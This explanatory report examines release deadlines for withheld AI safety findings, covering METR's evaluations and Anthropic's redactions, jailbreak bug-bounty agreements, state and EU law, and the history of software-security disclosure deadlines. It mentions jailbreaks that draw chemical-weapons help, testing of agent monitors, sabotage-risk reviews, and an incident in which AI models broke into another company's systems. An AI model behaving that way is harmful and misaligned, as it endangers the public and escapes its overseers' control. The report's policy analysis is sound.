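# Release deadlines for withheld AI safety findings

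## What a withheld finding is and what a release deadline would do

A release deadline for AI safety findings is a promise to publish a withheld result after a set date or once a set condition is met. The parties make this promise before anyone knows what the tests will show. Software security researchers have used such deadlines for years, and governments attach similar ones to secret papers. The proposal would apply them to findings about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. People who test these models sometimes learn things that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish immediately, and some of these findings never become public.

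### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests themselves. So do outsiders, called evaluators, who may be nonprofits, private firms, government institutes or independent researchers. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by their distance from the developer: in-house testing, testing under contract, and research by people who have no contract with the developer. The contract matters because a developer that grants access can also set terms for what the evaluator publishes.

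Most outside testing of frontier models has been done before release through an external interface, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The evaluator sends the model inputs and scores its outputs. Recently, some evaluators have had closer access. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk from AI agents working inside four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Evaluators working inside a developer see more sensitive material,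 some of it by accident, so there is more that the developer may want to keep unpublished.

A finding is a result of such a test that bears on the model's safety, together with the evidence for it. For example, suppose an evaluator discovers a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. With the right wording, the model answers 83 out of 100 questions about chemical weapons that it should refuse.

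The headline result is that score and the name of the model. The method is how the evaluator got the score: the model's version and settings, where the questions came from, who or what graded the answers, and how often a person checked the grading. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, also recommends reporting a margin of error. For a score of 83 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scored 87 might be no worse. The raw evidence is the transcripts and logs behind the score. The hazardous detail is the wording of the jailbreak and whatever the model then explained about chemical weapons.

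These parts are hard to separate. The transcripts contain the jailbreak. The flaw reports that Longpre and Appel recommend include instructions for reproducing the flaw, which developers need to fix it but attackers also need to exploit it. For public reports, the AAIMES Network suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked a dangerous set of questions, perhaps with made-up examples, instead of publishing the questions. Even then, the evaluator has to work out what a clever reader could infer from what is published.

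Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing only a finding's conclusion is not enough. Cotra worked on METR's report about an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, Cotra writes, but they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If only the conclusion appears, outsiders cannot tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one, and other developers cannot copy a safety practice they have never seen described. Cotra accepts some limits, noting that METR kept its own prompts and code out of the Hugging Face report. On this view, a finding is still partly withheld if its conclusion is public but its support is missing, and the loss is serious.

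### Three reasons for withholding

Publication of a finding might help attackers. It might help competitors. Or it might embarrass the developer.

The easiest reason to accept for withholding a finding is that attackers could use it. The AAIMES Network warns that publishing a jailbreak study in full would give them a step-by-step playbook against the models in the study. Commercial harm is also a real concern. Anthropic cites both reasons for not sharing all its safety information, and gives details of computing power and training as examples of what is commercially sensitive. Developers can withhold a lot for commercial reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

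Charnock and colleagues take embarrassment seriously as a motive for withholding findings, though it is not on Anthropic's list and would be surprising on any developer's. They write that developers may worry that on-site evaluators will uncover improprieties that bring reputational or legal trouble. Their example is a near miss, an incident that did no harm but exposed an important weakness, which someone may press the evaluator to leave out of a summary. They propose that the evaluator keep editorial control, so that a developer cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

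Editorial control applies only once there is a finding to edit, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to a problem that can arise earlier. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, and evaluators need their goodwill to get access to the next model, so an evaluator may feel some pressure to avoid results that would put that access at risk. If the evaluator never runs a test for this reason, a release deadline can't help because there is no finding to release.

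Evaluators also have their own reason to keep test questions secret. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, so published questions may end up in the training data, after which the test measures very little. Evaluators can withhold the questions and still publish the results.

The three reasons often apply to the same passage. A jailbreak that works on a company's best-selling model is useful to attackers and embarrassing to the company. If the company withholds the jailbreak and cites public safety, its explanation is true even if embarrassment mattered more, and a reader who sees only a gap in the text can't tell which reason mattered more.

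METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic marked each removal with a footnote giving a reason, and METR read the original passages to assess those reasons. Four footnotes cited the protection of intellectual property. METR thought this broadly fair, though one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth footnote cited public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but judged that the missing text would not have added much to the public's understanding of the risk.

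So the labels were roughly right, and nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic was hiding an embarrassment, but only someone who had read the missing text could establish that. METR also checked only the marked gaps. Anthropic had told it other things in private correspondence that never entered the report, and METR did not review whether each of those omissions was appropriate. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the entire *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it let the review appear without any redactions. Readers can see a gap marked with a footnote, but if Anthropic had used its veto, the public would have had no document showing that anything was missing.

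### Burial, embargo and the three release rules

Motives are hard to see from outside, so it makes sense to define the problem by the terms of the withholding. Burying a finding means withholding it with no date or condition for its release, even if the developer has an excellent reason. An embargo differs from burial in that the parties keep the finding from the public only for an agreed period.

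Embargoes are routine in software security as part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells whoever can fix it and tells the public later, under agreed terms. Their length varies widely. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large software projects, describes a maximum of 90 days, which is also the basic deadline of Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters. In the same discussion on a security mailing list, Greg Dahlman (2026) gives a 14-day limit for issues disclosed to such lists.

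A live hazard is information that would help someone cause serious harm if it came out now. A mitigation is a change that removes or reduces the danger, such as a software patch or a stronger safeguard. The jailbreak is a live hazard from the day the evaluator finds it until a good enough mitigation is in place.

Suppose the evaluator reports the jailbreak to the developer on 1 March 2027. Under release on mitigation, the evaluator publishes when the developer has fixed the problem, however long that takes. Under fixed-date release, the evaluator publishes a set time after the report, even if the problem remains. With a period of 90 days, that means 30 May 2027. Under the remaining rule, the evaluator publishes on whichever of those two days comes first. The table gives the publication date under each rule, depending on how quickly the developer acts.

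| When the developer fixes the jailbreak | Release on mitigation | Fixed-date release | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2027 | 10 April | 30 May, 50 days after the fix | 10 April |
| 20 August 2027 | 20 August | 30 May, 82 days before the fix | 30 May, 82 days before the fix |
| Never | Never | 30 May, with the jailbreak still working | 30 May, with the jailbreak still working |

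Release on mitigation does not give attackers a working jailbreak, provided that somebody competent has checked the fix. Its problem, shown in the bottom row, is that the developer controls the event that triggers publication. A developer that dislikes the finding can delay its release for as long as it likes by leaving the jailbreak on a list of things to fix, without having to forbid publication or argue about it. Meanwhile, the model's users remain exposed to a weakness that other people may discover.

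With a fixed release date, the developer no longer controls when the full report is published, but the date doesn't depend on whether the jailbreak has been fixed. If the fix arrives in August, anyone who reads the report on 30 May has 82 days to use the jailbreak, and if the fix never arrives, they can use it indefinitely. If the developer fixes it in April, the public still waits until 30 May for a report that was already safe to publish.

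Publishing on the day of the fix or the deadline, whichever comes first, removes the pointless wait when a fix is early, but it leaves the public as exposed as fixed-date release does when a fix is late. If the deadline is day D and the fix arrives later, on day F, a working jailbreak is public for F − D days under either rule.

No combination of these two triggers solves the problem in the bottom row, where the developer never fixes the jailbreak. A rule that covers the whole finding must either publish the jailbreak one day while it still works or keep the finding secret for good. There seem to be two ways to soften this choice. One is to hope that the deadline gives developers enough reason to fix the problem before the date arrives, though whether they would is an empirical question. The other is to split the finding. The evaluator could publish the headline and most of the method on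 30 May and withhold the wording of the jailbreak until it is fixed. The date would then make the finding harder to bury, and the condition would keep a working jailbreak out of print, but attackers would still learn from the headline that there is something to look for.

The invented case is simple because it involves one developer and a fixable problem. Longpre and Appel stress that flaws often transfer from one AI system to similar ones, so a jailbreak that one company has dealt with may still work on the models of several others. A rule that releases findings once a flaw is fixed would then have to specify which companies' models must be fixed. Commercially sensitive findings raise a different difficulty. If an evaluator's conclusion rests on details of how a company trains its models, there may be nothing to mitigate, in which case a rule that releases findings after mitigation would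 never take effect. The secrecy could then end only on a set date or under some other condition.

The question is whether an advance commitment to release findings would deter developers from withholding them permanently, without publishing details of hazards that are still dangerous. No general rule of this kind appears to exist for AI evaluation results, so current practice offers little direct guidance. The AAIMES Network provides one level of detail to the public, more to trusted bodies such as governments, and the most to the developer, but it sets no date or condition for releasing information to a wider audience. In their executive summary, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter and a narrow right of redaction, but they give no date on which a redaction would lapse.

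Longpre and Appel come closest to proposing such a deadline. Their Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports of flaws to every affected company, set a period before public disclosure of the sensitive ones, and help handle requests for more time while developers work on a fix. The proposal covers only flaws, not findings in general, and much would depend on how the center handled those requests. If a developer could keep renewing its extension until it fixed the flaw, the result would be release on mitigation rather than release by a deadline.

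## Who can withhold an AI evaluation finding today

Whether a developer can keep a finding secret depends mostly on what the finder signed before testing began. Someone who discovers a jailbreak and has signed nothing can publish it, though probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy and carries some legal risk. People who enter a bounty programme or test a model from inside the company have usually agreed to let the developer decide at least part of what the public sees. A few laws add duties, but these mainly cover documents that developers publish themselves.

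### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the jailbreak to the company, which grades it against criteria the researcher cannot see.

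Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements restrict disclosure broadly. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need the company's express consent before they tell outsiders about any jailbreak they find, "even resolved ones" (quoted in Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). OpenAI's agreement covers the prompts, the model's answers, the findings and all communication with the company.

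The case for keeping a jailbreak secret is strong while it still works, especially if it produces instructions for a chemical weapon, and much weaker after a fix. Some danger may remain, because the same wording could work on another company's model or a small variation could get round the fix. But under Anthropic's terms, a resolved flaw stays secret until the company agrees otherwise, whether or not either risk exists. Nothing in the quoted wording obliges Anthropic to give a reason for refusing or to answer by any date. Even release on mitigation, the rule most favourable to developers, would let researchers publish once the flaw was fixed.

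The agreements may also keep a finding from other people who could act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant who has reported a jailbreak to one company may then warn other companies whose models it also works on. They also object that the terms prevent disclosure to governments.

Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and found the process frustrating, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Their involvement with developers is a reason for some caution about their view that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. It matters less for their description of the terms, since they quote the wording.

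Anthropic has shown that a bounty-style programme can run without a non-disclosure agreement. In 2026 it opened one for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, though the programme doesn't pay. Researchers may tell other affected companies about it, and they may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

This is close to coordinated disclosure, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe no limit on how long the coordination can take. It therefore isn't clear what happens if Anthropic and a researcher never agree on a date, and much depends on how reasonable both sides are. A maximum period would give the programme a true deadline.

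Anthropic may have such different rules for cyberattacks and biological weapons because the hazards differ. A software company can patch a flaw that a model helped someone find, but nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen as quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure is a better explanation. The US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it could handle reports well. Both explanations could be true. The difference in hazard could justify a longer embargo for biological jailbreaks, but it does not obviously justify a permanent one for jailbreaks that no longer work anywhere.

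Most other developers offer even less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to feedback tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found a thumbs-down button with no acknowledgement of receipt and a legal complaint form with no promise of action.

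In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, along with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. No contract prevented Barton-Cooper from publishing the jailbreak, but doing so could have helped attackers. A conscientious researcher in this position withholds the finding even though no one forbids its release, and because the developer never acknowledges the report, the two sides have no agreed start date for an embargo.

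### METR's agreements with developers

Evaluators with inside access negotiate the terms of each engagement separately, so the terms vary. METR is the best documented case. Its earlier arrangements with some companies required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. After METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's model GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said the public version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not check this, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

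Reviews work a little differently when the developer writes the report and the evaluator comments on it. In 2025 METR received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. METR could compare the two drafts, which the public could not. When METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on. But it noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of faster progress.

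The evaluator had more freedom in METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report of early 2026. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. As a courtesy, METR showed them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor changes for accuracy or to add information.

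Two other terms weakened this freedom. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave for any reason without public notice. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

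METR also held back some things itself. It acknowledged that wanting to keep good working relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The omissions may have been harmless, since most editors would cut a weak and marginal claim. But no contract required them, and a rule about redactions would not have revealed them.

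By October 2026 METR was working with Anthropic under several sets of terms at once. METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. On 15 October, Anthropic had announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings under this arrangement. It can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information that the parties defined in advance, though Anthropic decides what belongs in each category. Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information from the assessment that METR began in August and published on 5 November.

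| METR's work | Could a company stop publication? | What could a company remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information | Any non-public information about itself |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about high-stakes misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Employee-like access, announced 15 October 2026 | No | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
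| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | METR kept control of its conclusions | Any non-public information |

Limiting removals to categories defined in advance is better than giving a developer an open-ended right to remove information, because the developer then has to fit an awkward fact into a category before removing it. The improvement is smaller if the developer also decides what fits, since a category such as "information about training" could cover much of what an evaluator learns.

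None of these arrangements, as METR, Anthropic or EconoTimes describe them, includes a date on which a redaction ends.

### The November 2026 redactions

The November assessment shows how a broad redaction right can affect a report whose conclusions the evaluator controls. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because models that help build their successors could leave less time to test each new model.

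The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the evaluation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, but that METR still got more access than it expected.

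METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

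It could also publish one substantial piece of evidence. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR's main estimate was that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

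At 1.1, progress has barely sped up, while at 2.9 Anthropic is doing nearly three years' work in one. The benchmark evidence alone therefore leaves plenty of room for disagreement. METR settled on about two partly because of other evidence it had seen, and Anthropic removed most of that evidence.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power through better methods), and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the table and notes elsewhere in the report covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

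The table makes these redactions better than the unmarked removals in the pilot, because readers know that evidence about bottlenecks, for example, exists and that METR took it into account. They still cannot judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. An honest evaluator could summarize a single clear measurement with little lost, but withholding ambiguous evidence is worse because outsiders might have interpreted it better. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

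The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, singles out METR's conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, which may be the most important one in the report for anyone deciding how urgently to act.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's stated reason, the risk of speeding up other developers, without endorsing it.

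The reason for withholding these items has some force, and it isn't purely commercial. Anyone who worries that AI development is moving too fast should hesitate to publish advice on speeding it up. But the argument also protects Anthropic's lead, and it applies to some items more than others. A description of a training method could clearly help a rival. Learning that Anthropic expects a certain bottleneck to matter next year might also help a rival decide where not to spend money, but it is less obvious how much. Outsiders can't tell which items would help a rival without seeing the text.

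There is decent evidence that Anthropic did not use its redaction right simply to remove embarrassing conclusions. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was subject to the same right. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

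METR could also reveal a difference between two versions of Anthropic's report. In August, the public version had put the speed-up in research below a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic could have tried to redact much of this because the figures were private, but the comparison was published.

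As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the cancellation, so the public knows that the question went unanswered. A release deadline would not help in such a case because there is no finding to release, but a rule could at least require evaluators and developers to publish the list of tests they had planned.

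Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the report couldn't have been published otherwise. The need to secure a company's cooperation is probably the best argument for a broad right to redact. Anthropic had given outsiders unusual access to training metrics, forecasts and staff interviews, and a company that expected all of it to be published might have refused, though no one can observe what would have happened under stricter terms. This argument supports letting a company redact now, but not obviously forever, since the company might well accept publication of its 2026 forecasts in 2029.

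### The British committee's request

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the complete report by 4 December. Byrne addressed the letter to Pip White, who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Byrne asked the company to explain each cut if it did not provide the full report.

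In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the redacted material was confidential, highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

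White gave one reason for all of the redactions. The letter contains no date or condition for releasing any of the material, such as a certain number of model generations having passed. METR's statement about the redactions, at the head of its report, sets no date either. Because a promise to keep assessing leaves the decision with Anthropic, this is burial rather than an embargo, however good the company's reasons.

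Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed the request. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that it could still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

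The distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is a good one, because Anthropic's stated worry is that rivals will learn something useful. Rivals do learn from a public report, but they learn from a confidential copy only if someone leaks it. Anthropic could reasonably fear a leak, since a committee has staff and members from several parties, and publishing is its ordinary business. But White's letter did not make that argument, and Byrne had not yet limited the request to a confidential copy when White wrote the letter.

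Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Examiners also keep most of what they learn confidential, but they work for a supervisor that can read the whole file and order the bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such powers, and no one with them receives the evidence automatically. If a public authority had read the redacted material, the public would have somewhat less reason to worry about not seeing it.

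Byrne's second letter was a request and cited no power to compel an answer. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal. A subpoena could override a contract between a developer and an evaluator, but legislators would have to issue one for each case and could do so only for findings they had heard about.

The British committee's report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists gaps in UK regulation, including a lack of statutory powers for access to models and independent verification of safety claims. The government's own testing body, the UK AI Security Institute, has therefore depended on developers' cooperation. In 2024, the institute said it would publish selected portions of its evaluation results but hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also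 intended to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. This policy largely lets the institute choose what to publish, and it set no date for releasing the rest.

### What the law requires

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have had to decide how much a developer may remove from a safety document. They have focused on who may see the full text and how long the developer must keep it.

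California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without defeating its purpose. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

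Embarrassment is not on that list, so a developer that removed a near miss from one of these reports would have to claim one of the permitted grounds, and might have to defend the claim to the state's attorney general. But trade secrecy is a broad ground, and it would probably cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's report.

The law also does not require a developer to release the withheld text later. After keeping it for five years, the developer may delete it, even if it has published nothing more. This is odd if one thinks of secrecy as temporary, because the five years could end just as the information was becoming harmless.

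The redaction rule applies to documents that developers publish to comply with the law. METR wrote and published its November assessment itself, so Anthropic's power over the text came from its agreement with METR. The legal duties to justify redactions and preserve the original do not automatically apply to that assessment. METR's table gave roughly the description that California's law would have required, but only because METR had negotiated the right to provide it.

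California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. An official body therefore receives the summaries, as Byrne wanted for the METR evidence, but the state exempts them from its public records law, so the public has no right to request them.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with stronger provisions on evidence. That version required a large developer to publish its safety protocol with appropriate redactions and to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. For the same period, the developer had to keep records of its tests and results detailed enough for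 a third party to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it much closer to California's law. Even the stronger June version set no date for releasing the redacted material to the public.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter give a detailed report on each model that may pose systemic risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They publish a summary if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary should include a high-level description of the risk assessment results, but developers may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal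 sensitive commercial information.

The European approach gives a regulator much more information than the British committee has been able to obtain. The public, however, gets a summary, so readers may see no gap in the text and no footnote explaining one. Under the Code's transparency chapter, developers keep old versions of a model's technical documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, but the Code does not require them to publish those records afterward.

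## How disclosure deadlines work in software security

Unlike an AI evaluator with inside access, a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software has usually signed no contract with the company that makes it. The company can ask the researcher to stay quiet, but it can't enforce that request by contract. A disclosure deadline is therefore the researcher's own promise about how long to keep the flaw secret.

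### From private report to publication

Whoever finds a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, the company or group of volunteers that maintains the software. Google's Project Zero sends the vendor a detailed technical description and the deadline. By default it tells nobody else, not even other organisations that the flaw affects. Project Zero (2019) explains that sharing reports more widely under embargo had made leaks more likely and patches slower.

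A disclosure deadline runs from the day the researcher reports the flaw, whether or not the vendor agrees that the flaw is real. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, says it typically starts counting even earlier, from the first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay the deadline by ignoring the email. Under this rule, the deadline for Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report to SpaceXAI would have started running even though the report drew only an automatic reply.

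The vendor then confirms the flaw, writes a patch, tests it and ships it to users. Project Zero's researchers often suggest a patch themselves and check the vendor's version. Several times they have found that a first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw.

On publication day, Project Zero makes public the flaw's entry in its online tracker, which only the team could read until then. The entry often includes code that demonstrates the flaw, but rarely a complete attack.

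Under the rules that Project Zero described in 2025, if a vendor replied that a report was invalid or that it would not fix the problem, Project Zero published the details without waiting for the deadline, along with its assessment of the vendor's answer. If the vendor didn't consider the flaw a security problem, there was no security reason to keep it secret. The rule gave vendors a good reason to read reports carefully before dismissing them. It would be a poor rule for a jailbreak that produces help with chemical weapons, because publishing it is dangerous whether or not the developer counts jailbreaks as security flaws.

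### Where the 45-day deadline came from

The earliest arrangement was release on mitigation, which worked badly according to one influential account, Schneier's *Full Disclosure* (2001). Schneier recalls that people who found flaws used to alert vendors quietly. After CERT/CC was founded in 1988, they could also report flaws to it, and it checked them, told the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. Vendors had little reason to hurry, because the details stayed private until then. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

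Frustrated researchers began to publish full details of flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice they called full disclosure. Vendors then rushed to produce patches, but attackers read the same lists and used the details to build tools.

Schneier, a security specialist, supported full disclosure and gives no counts, so his causal claim is a participant's judgement. But Project Zero's researchers report a similar experience. They let vendors set the timing for more than a decade before adopting deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

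CERT/CC announced its compromise in a message to Bugtraq, saying that from 9 October it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). The news site CNET presented the policy as a threat to vendors in an article headlined *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000).

The deadline was also meant to discourage researchers from publishing flaws early. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, whose main wording dates from 2000, explains that people who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish a flaw themselves to force the vendor to act. A researcher who knows that the details will come out in 45 days has less reason to release them today. CERT/CC considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help.

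CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline is a default. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It negotiates other dates with vendors when necessary, and it doesn't promise to publish every report.

Even Schneier thought researchers should first tell the vendor that they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if attackers could use them to cause serious harm. A deadline does not help much with such flaws, since they may be just as dangerous when it expires.

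### Project Zero's rule from 2014 to 2026

When Project Zero began in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, and it published sooner if the vendor fixed the flaw sooner. Google (2015) called the 90-day limit a middle-of-the-road choice. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, and ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120.

Under this rule, Google disclosed a flaw in a Microsoft product in January 2015, two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz, a senior director at its security response centre, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

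Betz also argued more generally for publishing flaws only after they are mitigated. Most customers cannot protect themselves until the vendor ships a patch, so early publication mainly helps attackers. Vendors also need different amounts of time, because repairing an online service differs from repairing an old platform on which thousands of companies have built software. Betz wrote that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix, but far more of those published early. The post gives no figures for either claim, and victims may never notice an attack that uses a secret flaw.

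Google kept the deadline but, from February 2015, allowed up to 14 extra days if the vendor named a patch date within that period. This would have covered the two days Microsoft needed. If a vendor needed another two months, Google would still publish on day 90.

When a vendor fixed a flaw quickly, Project Zero could publish the details as soon as the patch was out, which left users no time to install it. Willis (2020) announced a one-year trial called "Full 90", under which Project Zero would publish on day 90 regardless of when the fix came. A vendor that fixed a flaw on day 20 would have 70 days to get the patch onto people's machines. Project Zero hoped this would reward fast fixes and leave time for more thorough patches.

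Project Zero's trial didn't work very well. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors produced patches, and vendors still worried that details would appear before most users had updated. Project Zero replaced the trial with a rule called "90 + 30". If a vendor fixed the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it published them on day 90 unless the vendor had arranged a 14-day grace period.

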